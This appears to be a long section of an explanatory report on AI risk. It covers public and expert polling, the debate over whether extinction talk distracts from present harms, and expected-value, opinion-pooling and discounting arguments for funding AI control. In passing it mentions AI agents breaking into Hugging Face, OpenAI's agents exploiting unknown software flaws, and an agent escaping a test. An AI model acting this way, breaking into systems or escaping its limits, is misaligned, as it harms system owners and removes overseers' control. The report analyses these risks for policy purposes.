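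| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

The public as a whole expects a decade of AI research to change very little on most of these tasks. In 2024, AI Impacts' researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. People who expect so little progress have good reason to give low probabilities to disasters that only much more capable systems could cause.

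This explanation works less well for the disaster in Wave 9. The experts thought it would most likely come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and an unreliable system can cause a deadly error. In YouGov's poll, 45% of respondents had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information. Perhaps the public just doesn't know how widely companies are installing it.

#### Fear without experience?

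Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, saw Politico's poll results as a sign of an ordinary technology panic. In every country polled except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI, and Chilson expects fear to subside once those people use it more.

In YouGov (2025), 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all respondents. But fear of extinction doesn't clearly decline with familiarity. In December 2024, YouGov found that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. Monmouth found no substantial difference in either year between people who had heard a lot about AI and those who had heard little. Worry did vary with education in 2015, when 28% of college graduates were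 worried, compared with 54% of people who had not gone beyond high school. Perhaps people come to like the tools they use without changing their minds about what later systems might do.

### AI itself or people using AI?

More people fear what others will do with AI than what AI will do on its own. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Two weeks earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried about people using AI to cause harm.

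An earlier poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, also found widespread fear of misuse. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten adults thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43% thought this very likely. Similarly, more of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts were concerned about misuse by dangerous groups than about misaligned AI.

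Still, a third of Americans fear autonomous agents more, and many others want protection from them. About eight in ten told the Associated Press and NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 57% were very concerned that people would have less oversight of decisions, a larger share than for any other listed item except deepfakes. That worry is close to the passive form of loss of control.

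For some of the most common fears, we can't tell from the polls whom people blame. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the largest share for any risk the broadcaster reported. Respondents might have been thinking of criminals using a chatbot or of agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

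## Does attention to remote risk come at the cost of present harms?

According to the *distraction argument*, talk of human extinction draws attention, money and lawmakers' time away from the harms AI already causes. Experiments on 10,800 people suggest that such talk does not make the public worry less about those harms. The evidence on budgets and legislation is more limited, but most of it shows work on present harms growing since 2023.

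### The case for distraction

A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. If it holds five on AI and spends three of them on extinction, then biased hiring systems, surveillance and fraud have to share the other two. In the magazine *Noema* in 2023, Blake Richards and three other researchers added that people take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a subject raised by a few prominent people can crowd out others. (They were mainly worried about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics losing out.)

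Critics also argue that AI companies benefit from attention to existential risk. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for action on actual risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial as arguing that the doomsday story encourages countries to race for AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. A rule that applies only to future systems also costs a company nothing today.

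People already harmed by AI go unheard. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned in 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first shifts resources and legislative attention away from present ones. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends this argument to poorer countries, and accuses wealthy ones of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It cites Kenya, where organised misinformation was a problem even before chatbots.

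Others who have made versions of the argument include the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch. A committee of the British House of Lords also warned against distraction, although it thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, gave the same warning. The two executives' support complicates the claim about who gains, because a company that wants to sell AI without new restrictions has a reason to call extinction a distraction, just as a rival that advertises its caution has a reason to talk about extinction.

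Talk of extinction distracts from present harms if those harms would have received noticeably more attention, money or legislation had people talked about extinction less. This could be true even if everyone is sincere and the total amount of attention isn't fixed. It is hard to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into four claims: that talk about existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. They find little evidence for any of these claims. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives dominate policy debates in other industries too, and in tobacco and energy they usually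 played risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2024 and signed several on deepfakes.

One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper isn't a neutral source. Its replies to the claim about hype are also stronger than its replies to the claim about time. California's legislators had to debate and pass the bill that Newsom vetoed, and we don't know how they would otherwise have used that time. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible.

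### What people think after reading about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide the best test of the argument's psychological side in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes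 are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it. Ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

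| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after headlines about extinction | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

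Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is statistically clear. The one decrease, in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly misses the usual 0.05 significance threshold. It did not recur in the larger third study, whose result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small effect on perceived impact is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

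Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. The ratings support this less well. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely, which is unsurprising because such harms already happen, but they rated the impact of both kinds about the same. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves no room to rate extinction far above job losses. Public polls support the conclusion better, since they show more people very concerned about deepfakes than about extinction.

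The experiments can't show how attention to remote risk affects budgets, laws or news coverage. A participant can rate two harms nine out of ten, but a lawmaker with time for only one has to choose between them. A newspaper editor also has to drop one story to run another, and Hoes and Gilardi's control group read no coverage that the headlines about extinction could displace. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

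### Attention and money after 2023

Google searches about the present harms of AI mostly rose after warnings about extinction got heavy news coverage in the spring of 2023, according to an analysis that Swoboda and colleagues cite. If the warnings had drawn attention away from those harms, searches should have fallen. Compared with the months between ChatGPT's release and that spring, searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much a figure normally varies), and searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0. Searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell by 0.5. Several critics of the extinction story also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

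General interest in AI was also growing, so present harms might have gained even more attention without the warnings. The analysis tried to separate the effect of the warnings from that of general interest statistically. Interest in extinction seemed to lower searches about copyright somewhat and to raise searches for Buolamwini's organisation by a similar amount. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The method assumes that no unmeasured event affected both searches about extinction and searches about present harms, which is doubtful because so much happened in AI that spring.

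Governments did not drop present harms either. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor later revoked, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month fits the distraction argument better, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with topics related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. That is a reasonable division of work if ministers give those processes comparable attention, but we can't tell from the summit's agenda whether they do.

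Arvind Narayanan, who with Sayash Kapoor opposes basing policy on estimates of existential risk, has since said he was wrong to think that attention to such risk distracts from present harms. He thinks safety and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, though they rarely cooperate. His change of mind carries some weight because it goes against his own side in the wider dispute.

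Grants to prominent critics also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for Gebru's research institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings, but larger commitments followed. In 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, promised $500 million over five years for work, democracy, education, security and the arts, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports that the shared fund awarded $8 million in its first grants and set aside $10 million for an open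 call. DAIR and the AI Now Institute, another home of prominent critics, each received $500,000, according to Causeartist's *Humanity AI awards $18M to shape AI for the public good*.

Donors worried about catastrophe still seem to spend more than donors focused on present harms. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025. The ten foundations' pledge averages $100 million a year. These figures are only a partial comparison because they leave out governments, universities, companies and many other donors.

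A funding gap also does not show that donors moved money from present harms to AI safety. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists AI safety as one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports. If Coefficient Giving had not worried about catastrophe, it might well have given the money to one of the others rather than to work on biased hiring systems. Some foundations fund both. The Packard Foundation belongs to the group of ten and also gave $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 for meetings of scientists on AI safety, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

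### When experts compare the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, gives reason to doubt that the serious risks fall into two groups, present and existential, as much of this dispute assumes. The team questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, in three rounds from September to November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions in each round and sees the others' anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

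For each risk, experts divided 100% probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios: business as usual, in which nobody adds new measures against AI risk, and one in which governments and organisations take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. Under business as usual, the average probability of the top level, "catastrophic", was more than 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With the measures, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. These are the figures the study gives for the most relevant risks.

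| Risk | Catastrophic, business as usual | Catastrophic, with measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | – |
| Environmental harm | – | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | – | 11% |

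These numbers are alarming partly because "catastrophic" covers so much. An outcome counts if it reaches the top level in any of ten areas of harm, such as a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, a "total surveillance state" or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe from false information at 12.8% may be thinking of civil unrest or economic damage rather than mass death.

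It would also be wrong to combine the 18 probabilities as if they were independent. That calculation would give a chance of about 85% or more of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The study warns against it because the catastrophes are probably correlated. A single disaster could also count under several headings, for example as both a cyberattack and a dangerous capability.

Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and specialists may overrate the danger they study. All 272 experts could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three at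 random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The leading concern received only about twice that share, and nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose it.

Of the five risks that stayed above 10%, campaigners on present harms often work on environmental harm and inequality, while people worried about catastrophe usually study dangerous capabilities and weapons. Both groups worry about power centralisation. Someone who divided a budget according to these ratings would have to fund work from both groups. But the ratings don't show how much each should get, because the team did not ask which measures work or what they cost.

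The study also partly supports the complaint that the people most exposed go unheard. Experts rated AI users and members of the public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and developers and governments as the most responsible for dealing with them. Yet of the 211 experts whose region the study lists, only five came from Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean. Both camps could be overlooking present harms in those regions.

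### Measures that serve both concerns

The competition for money and time matters less where one measure reduces both kinds of harm, as incident reporting can. A hospital whose software misjudges some groups of patients and a developer whose agent escapes from a test both need to record the failure, tell someone outside the organization and find the cause. How much reporting helps with both concerns depends on which incidents the rule covers. If the law covers only incidents that kill people or cause a billion dollars of damage, a lender whose software wrongly turns away thousands of applicants doesn't have to report it.

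Similarly, an outside inspector with access to a model can test it both for bias and for a tendency to exceed its instructions. Governments have begun to set up such inspections, but Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes the official testing bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union as small teams that depend on outside expertise. More inspectors and better access would therefore help with both concerns. But once an agency has hired its staff, the more time they spend on hacking tests, the less they have for examining hiring software.

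Better security protects customers' data from criminals and makes powerful models harder to steal. The MIT-led team points out that other safeguards built into a general-purpose model can also reduce several risks at once, because the same model can write malware, produce disinformation and help design weapons. The team doesn't expect such safeguards to fix inequality or the concentration of power, which call for competition policy and protection for workers.

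Some people argue that existential risk from AI needs hardly any separate work. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, AI can become an existential danger only through human carelessness, malice or bad regulation, and we already have good reasons to reduce those. Of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's breaches fit this argument because human error made them possible, but the attack by OpenAI's agents fits it less well because the agents also exploited unknown software flaws. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people have to study extreme scenarios to learn which kinds of carelessness could lead to them. If any failure to foresee a danger counts as carelessness, the argument is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

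Other measures help with only one concern. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may reduce discrimination but do little to stop a capable system from pursuing an unwanted aim. A developer with enough staff can both clean its data and study misalignment, so the two efforts compete only for resources.

Efforts to reduce present harms and remote risks conflict over whether developers should publish their most capable models for anyone to download and modify. Publication lets outside researchers look for bias without the company's permission, and lets small firms and poorer countries build on a model instead of depending on a few suppliers. But it also lets anyone remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. More money would not remove this conflict, because the same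 free access creates both the benefits and the dangers. Developers could instead let approved researchers inspect an unpublished model. This would help with the search for bias, but small firms would still depend on the supplier, and the company might still choose the inspectors.

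## How much weight does a remote harm get if the estimates are taken at face value?

A funder that can't afford every programme can choose between present and remote harms by accepting the experts' probabilities as they stand and comparing *expected values*, which weight each possible outcome by its probability. On that basis, lowering a 5% chance of human extinction to 4.9% is worth more than saving three million lives for certain. If the chance is really 0.5%, and the same programme lowers it by the same proportion, saving the three million lives is worth more. Published estimates of the chance fall on both sides of the point where the two are worth the same.

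### One number from people who disagree

Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. A *pooling rule* combines their estimates into one. The table shows the results of three common rules and how each result changes if the most optimistic or most pessimistic person gives a more extreme answer.

| Rule | Pooled estimate | If 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | If 80% becomes 99.9% |
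|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.2% | 21.2% | 25.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.3% | 1.4% | 14.4% |

Bates used the geometric mean of odds for his headline estimate. Here it is the fifth root of the product of the five people's odds, about 0.056, which corresponds to a probability of 5.3%. It is sensitive to extreme answers at both ends, whereas the mean is almost the same whether the optimist meant one in a thousand or one in a million. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which is useful if those answers might be careless.

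The mean is suitable when each of the five seems equally likely to be right. It also keeps probabilities consistent. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen, and three experts who each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%. Scaling the numbers up to total 100% would make the probability of one event depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

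Suppose two experts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One divides it into 8% for extinction and 2% for permanent disempowerment, and the other does the reverse. If we take the geometric mean of their probabilities for each outcome (extinction, disempowerment and no catastrophe) and scale the results to total 100%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8.2%. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) explain in *Opinion Pooling* that weighted averages are the only rules that always preserve such agreement and use only people's credences in the event itself.

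The best argument for geometric pooling is that people may have different evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, describe two people who start with the same beliefs about two tosses of a coin. One then sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Between them they know that the sequence was heads-tails. Pooling their probabilities for the four sequences geometrically makes heads-tails certain. Averaging them gives heads-heads and tails-tails a probability of one third each, even though the second person has ruled out heads-heads and the first has ruled out tails-tails.

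But pooling in this way requires a probability from each person for every possible sequence, and Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that it would be easier to ask each person what they saw. When people instead pool their opinions about how biased a coin is, the geometric rule gives the evidence only half its proper strength. People who estimate AI risk also share most of their evidence, since they have read many of the same arguments.

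Another advantage of geometric pooling is that it gives the same result whether people pool their estimates before or after they update on news. Suppose all five people think the incidents of 2026 are three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. If each person updates first, the mean of their new estimates is 30.4%. If we average first and then update the 21.2% mean, we get 44.7%. Geometric pooling gives 14.3% either way.

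Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this counts against the mean, because people who thought the news more likely beforehand should now get more weight. If the incidents had a 90% chance in a world headed for catastrophe and a 30% chance in a safe one, the person who initially put catastrophe at 80% would have given them a 78% chance, and the person who put it at 0.1% would have given them about 30%. Weighting the five updated estimates by the chance each person gave the incidents also produces an average of 44.7%.

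Tests on real forecasts favour rules based on odds. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested one such rule in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, using forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and found that it beat several widely used rules. Readers who replied to *Average probabilities, not log odds* reported that the median and the geometric mean of odds also did better than the mean on the forecasting site Metaculus. These results are good reasons to use such rules for predicting elections and coups. It is less clear that the results apply to extinction, where nobody can check whether the extreme answers come from better information.

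For comparing expected values, the mean seems the better starting point, because the expected number of deaths is proportional to the probability. But giving the five people equal weight is a substantial assumption. One reader of the post imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery, nine of whom say one in 100 million and one of whom says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a great bargain. Among our five, the 80% estimate accounts for 16 of the 21.2 percentage points. Anyone who uses 21.2% should therefore be willing to say that the person who gave it has a one-in-five chance of being right.

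### Saving lives now or lowering a small risk

Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes that cost the same. The medical programme corrects faulty diagnostic software and prevents 100,000 deaths a year for 30 years, or 3 million. The control programme reduces the chance that AI will kill everyone in 30 years. If that chance is 5% and the programme cuts it to 4.9%, the expected number of deaths prevented is 8 million (0.1% of 8 billion).

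The break-even is the risk at which the two programmes prevent the same expected number of deaths:

risk × 1/50 × 8 billion = 3 million

The control programme does more good than the medical programme if the risk is above 1.875%, and less if it is below.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths prevented by the control programme | Better programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 160,000 | Medical |
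| 0.5% | 800,000 | Medical |
| 1% | 1.6 million | Medical |
| 5% | 8 million | Control |
| 20% | 32 million | Control |
| 80% | 128 million | Control |

Of the five people whose estimates we pooled, two gave estimates that favour the medical programme and three gave estimates that favour the control programme. All three pooled estimates also favour the control programme, though it prevents 34 million expected deaths at 21.2% and only 8 million at 5%. The median extinction forecasts from the 2022 tournament, 3% for AI specialists and 0.38% for superforecasters, lead to opposite choices, so a government has to decide which group to believe.

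The estimate that the control programme would cut the risk by a fiftieth is at least as uncertain as the 5% estimate of the risk itself. At a risk of 5%, the programme only has to remove 1/133 of the danger to match the medical programme, but nobody has measured how much any safety programme removes. The programme could also do harm even if its expected cut is a fiftieth. That would be the expected cut if it had a 60% chance of reducing the risk by a twentieth and a 40% chance of raising it by a fortieth, perhaps because it made developers overconfident.

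The two programmes also differ in how likely they are to save anyone. The medical programme saves people every year, while the control programme has only a 0.1% chance of preventing extinction. This difference doesn't matter in a comparison of expected values, though some people think it should when the chances are very small.

### Does a later death count for less?

So far a death in 30 years has counted as much as a death today. Economists usually apply a *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which later benefits and harms count for less. At 3%, one death next year counts as 1/1.03, or 0.97, of a death today, and one in 30 years counts as 1/1.03³⁰, or 0.41. The extinction deaths all come at the end of the 30 years, so discounting shrinks the control programme's benefit more than the medical programme's.

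| Discount rate | Medical programme | Control programme, 5% risk | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 million | 8.0 million | 1.9% |
| 1% | 2.6 million | 5.9 million | 2.2% |
| 3% | 2.0 million | 3.3 million | 3.0% |
| 7% | 1.2 million | 1.1 million | 5.9% |

The control programme still comes out ahead at a 3% discount rate, but by less, and it falls behind once the rate rises slightly above 6%. Over longer periods, discounting outweighs every other factor. At 3%, the 8 million expected deaths would count as about 416,000 if the catastrophe were 100 years away. If it were 500 years away, one death today would outweigh 2.6 million deaths then.

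Many philosophers think results like these show that it is wrong to discount lives merely because they come later. Frank Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a century later. The injury hurts the child as much as it would hurt a child today, and the delay doesn't seem to make leaving the glass more acceptable.

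Parfit accepted that there are good reasons to give some later benefits less weight, but thought each reason should be stated and counted separately. One reason is that people will probably be richer, and an extra $100 matters less to a rich person. If incomes grow by 2% a year, a 3% discount rate for money may therefore contain no bias toward the present. This reason doesn't apply to deaths, because being richer doesn't make dying less bad, and people who grow richer are generally willing to pay more to avoid it.

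Another reason to discount a remote harm is uncertainty, since something else may prevent the harm first. But a forecaster who has put the risk at 5% should already have allowed for that, so discounting for it counts it twice. The Stern Review of the economics of climate change (2006) used a discount rate of just 0.1% a year to cover the chance that humanity won't be there to benefit.

A third reason is that money can earn interest. At 3%, $100 grows to $243 in 30 years and might then save more lives than it could now. This is a reason to invest the money and spend it later, if spending it later will still work, but not to think that the later lives matter less.

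The economist Kenneth Arrow defended some preference for the present. If later generations count fully and investment is productive, each generation may have to give up a very large share of its income for its successors, and he thought people could reasonably refuse. Parfit's framework also accepts that we might be allowed to favour ourselves and people close to us. But that depends on our relationship to them, so it doesn't explain why strangers in 2500 should count only a tiny fraction as much as strangers in 2100.

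### Harms that need early action

Some harms need action long before they occur, and people often confuse this with the question of how much later deaths count. Suppose an asteroid is on course for Earth. Ignoring the finer points of orbital motion, a push that changes its speed by one centimetre a second moves it roughly 3,000 kilometres if made ten years before impact, but only about 300 kilometres if made one year before. Someone who discounts later deaths heavily may still have good reason to push the asteroid now, because a small push won't work later.

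AI is more difficult because nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive. Suppose they are equally likely to arrive in any of the next 30 years, and the research needed to control them takes 12 years. If the research starts now, it has an 18/30, or 60%, chance of finishing in time. If it starts in five years, the chance falls to 13/30, or 43%. Negotiating treaties, setting up inspection agencies and training researchers also take years, and a larger budget later can't make up most of the lost time.

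A long lead time can also be a reason to wait. People who work on control methods today may prepare for a kind of system that nobody ends up building, and later researchers will know more about the real ones. Someone who gives future lives full weight could therefore still choose to save money for later work. The choice depends on which tasks are slow and likely to be useful for many kinds of system, such as training inspectors, and which can't be done until the system is built.

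All of this applies to near-term harms too. A court case about a biased hiring system can take years, and workers who will lose their jobs to AI need retraining before that happens.

### What is it worth to people now alive?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much Americans should pay to reduce the risk if they care only about people now alive. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that value, Jones calculates, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes within 20 years, that could justify spending about 5% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of a country's yearly output) every year, provided that the spending removed the whole risk.

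Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The AI risk he has in mind includes misuse as well as loss of control. According to Gilson (2026), he considers one scenario in which someone uses AI to make a weapon such as a supervirus, and another in which a superintelligent AI wipes people out, perhaps without malice.

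Spending won't remove the whole risk, so Jones also built a model with diminishing returns. In the main case there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years. No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones discounts the future at about 1% a year. The model's best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. These are the results when one assumption changes at a time:

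| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Preventing a death is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| As many future people count as are alive now | 29.5% |

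Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values picked at random, including risks anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. According to the summary of the Jones chapter published later in 2025, spending at least 1% is justified in most scenarios.

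However, the model's figures look too high on its own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person nearly 1.6 years of output, or about $134,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The March 2025 version of the model seems to compare the value of a person's remaining lifetime with the cost of one year's spending, though the spending lasts ten years.

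If we count all ten years, the model's 8.3% and 15.8% apply to risks of 5% and 10% rather than 0.5% and 1%. Under the main case's other assumptions, it is best to spend nothing when the risk is below about 2.4%. The superforecasters' 0.38% would then justify no spending of this kind, while a 5% risk of death within ten years would still justify a great deal. AI researchers' medians of 5% and 10% can't settle whether such spending is justified, because they include disempowerment without extinction and mostly have no time limit.

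The correction doesn't show that current spending is enough. The model assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk, and the first few projects may reduce risk far more per dollar. One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion, more than 800 times the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. A cheap project that clearly lowers the risk can be worth funding even if spending on the scale of Jones's main case is not.

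### If future generations count

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom argued that this loss is far larger than the deaths of the people alive at the time. Earth could stay habitable for another billion years. If a billion people live here at a time, each for about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Settling space could make the number vastly larger.

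With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point saves an expected 100 million lives. The control programme, which lowers it by a tenth of a percentage point, would save an expected 10 trillion, over a thousand times the number of people now alive. The medical programme's 3 million hardly matter by comparison, and even a risk of 0.1% would make the control programme far better. Bostrom concluded in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should put reducing existential risk ahead of almost everything else, including faster technological progress.

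The argument depends on counting it as a loss when a person never comes to exist, which many people reject. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we should make people happy but have no duty to make more happy people. On that view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people alive at the time, and the calculation stays close to the 8 million. Someone who is unsure can give missing lives partial weight, but Bostrom's numbers are so large that even a weight of one in 10,000 leaves the control programme with a billion expected lives.

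### Would humanity last long enough?

David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but objects in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that people who think the risk is high should expect the future to be short. Surviving this century is worth 10¹⁶ lives only if humanity survives later centuries too. A billion years is ten million centuries, and even at a risk of one in a million per century, the chance of surviving them all would be about 1 in 22,000.

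Thorstad's simplest model assumes that every century is equally valuable and has the same risk, r. If humanity gets through this century, it can then expect to last 1/r centuries on average. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting through by f × r. The value of the cut, measured in centuries of human life, is therefore:

f × r × 1/r = f

The risk cancels out. The table shows this for a cut of a fiftieth.

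| Risk per century | Cut in this century's risk | Average number of centuries gained by surviving | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 points | 100 | 0.02 centuries |
| 5% | 0.1 points | 20 | 0.02 centuries |
| 20% | 0.4 points | 5 | 0.02 centuries |

A higher risk gives the programme more risk to remove, but it shortens the future that the programme protects by the same proportion. The two effects cancel, which is surprising because people usually treat a higher p(doom) as a reason to value risk reduction more. Even removing this century's entire risk is worth no more than one century of human life.

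Thorstad's objection undermines the astronomical figures but not the case for the control programme. If the population stays at 8 billion and people live for about 80 years, a century contains around 10 billion lives, and a fiftieth of that is 200 million. This is far below Bostrom's 10 trillion but more than 60 times the medical programme's 3 million. The objection doesn't change the estimate of 8 million for someone who doesn't count lives that never begin, because that estimate already excludes future generations.

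#### Replies to Thorstad

The future might get better or more populous. If each century is worth more than the one before by the value of the first, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, the value of cutting the risk by a fraction f rises from f to f/r. At a risk of 5%, cutting it by a fiftieth is then worth 0.4 of the first century instead of 0.02. But this reply is much stronger for people who think the risk is low, since at 20% the figure is only 0.1.

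Another reply is that some measures lower the risk permanently. A reliable method for controlling AI would still be useful in later centuries. If the control programme cut the risk by a fiftieth in *every* century, from 5% to 4.9%, it would add about 0.4 centuries, or 4 billion lives. Few programmes could plausibly achieve that, because later dangers may be nothing like the present ones.

The most influential reply is that humanity is passing through a *time of perils*, a dangerous period that will be followed by a much safer one if people survive it. Suppose the risk is 5% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Surviving this century then gains 10,000 centuries on average, and the control programme is worth 100 billion lives. Even with a 1% credence in the time of perils and 99% in a constant risk, the expected value is about 1.2 billion lives, six times the 200 million under constant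 risk alone. As with the five estimates, the mean gives a lot of weight to an extreme possibility.

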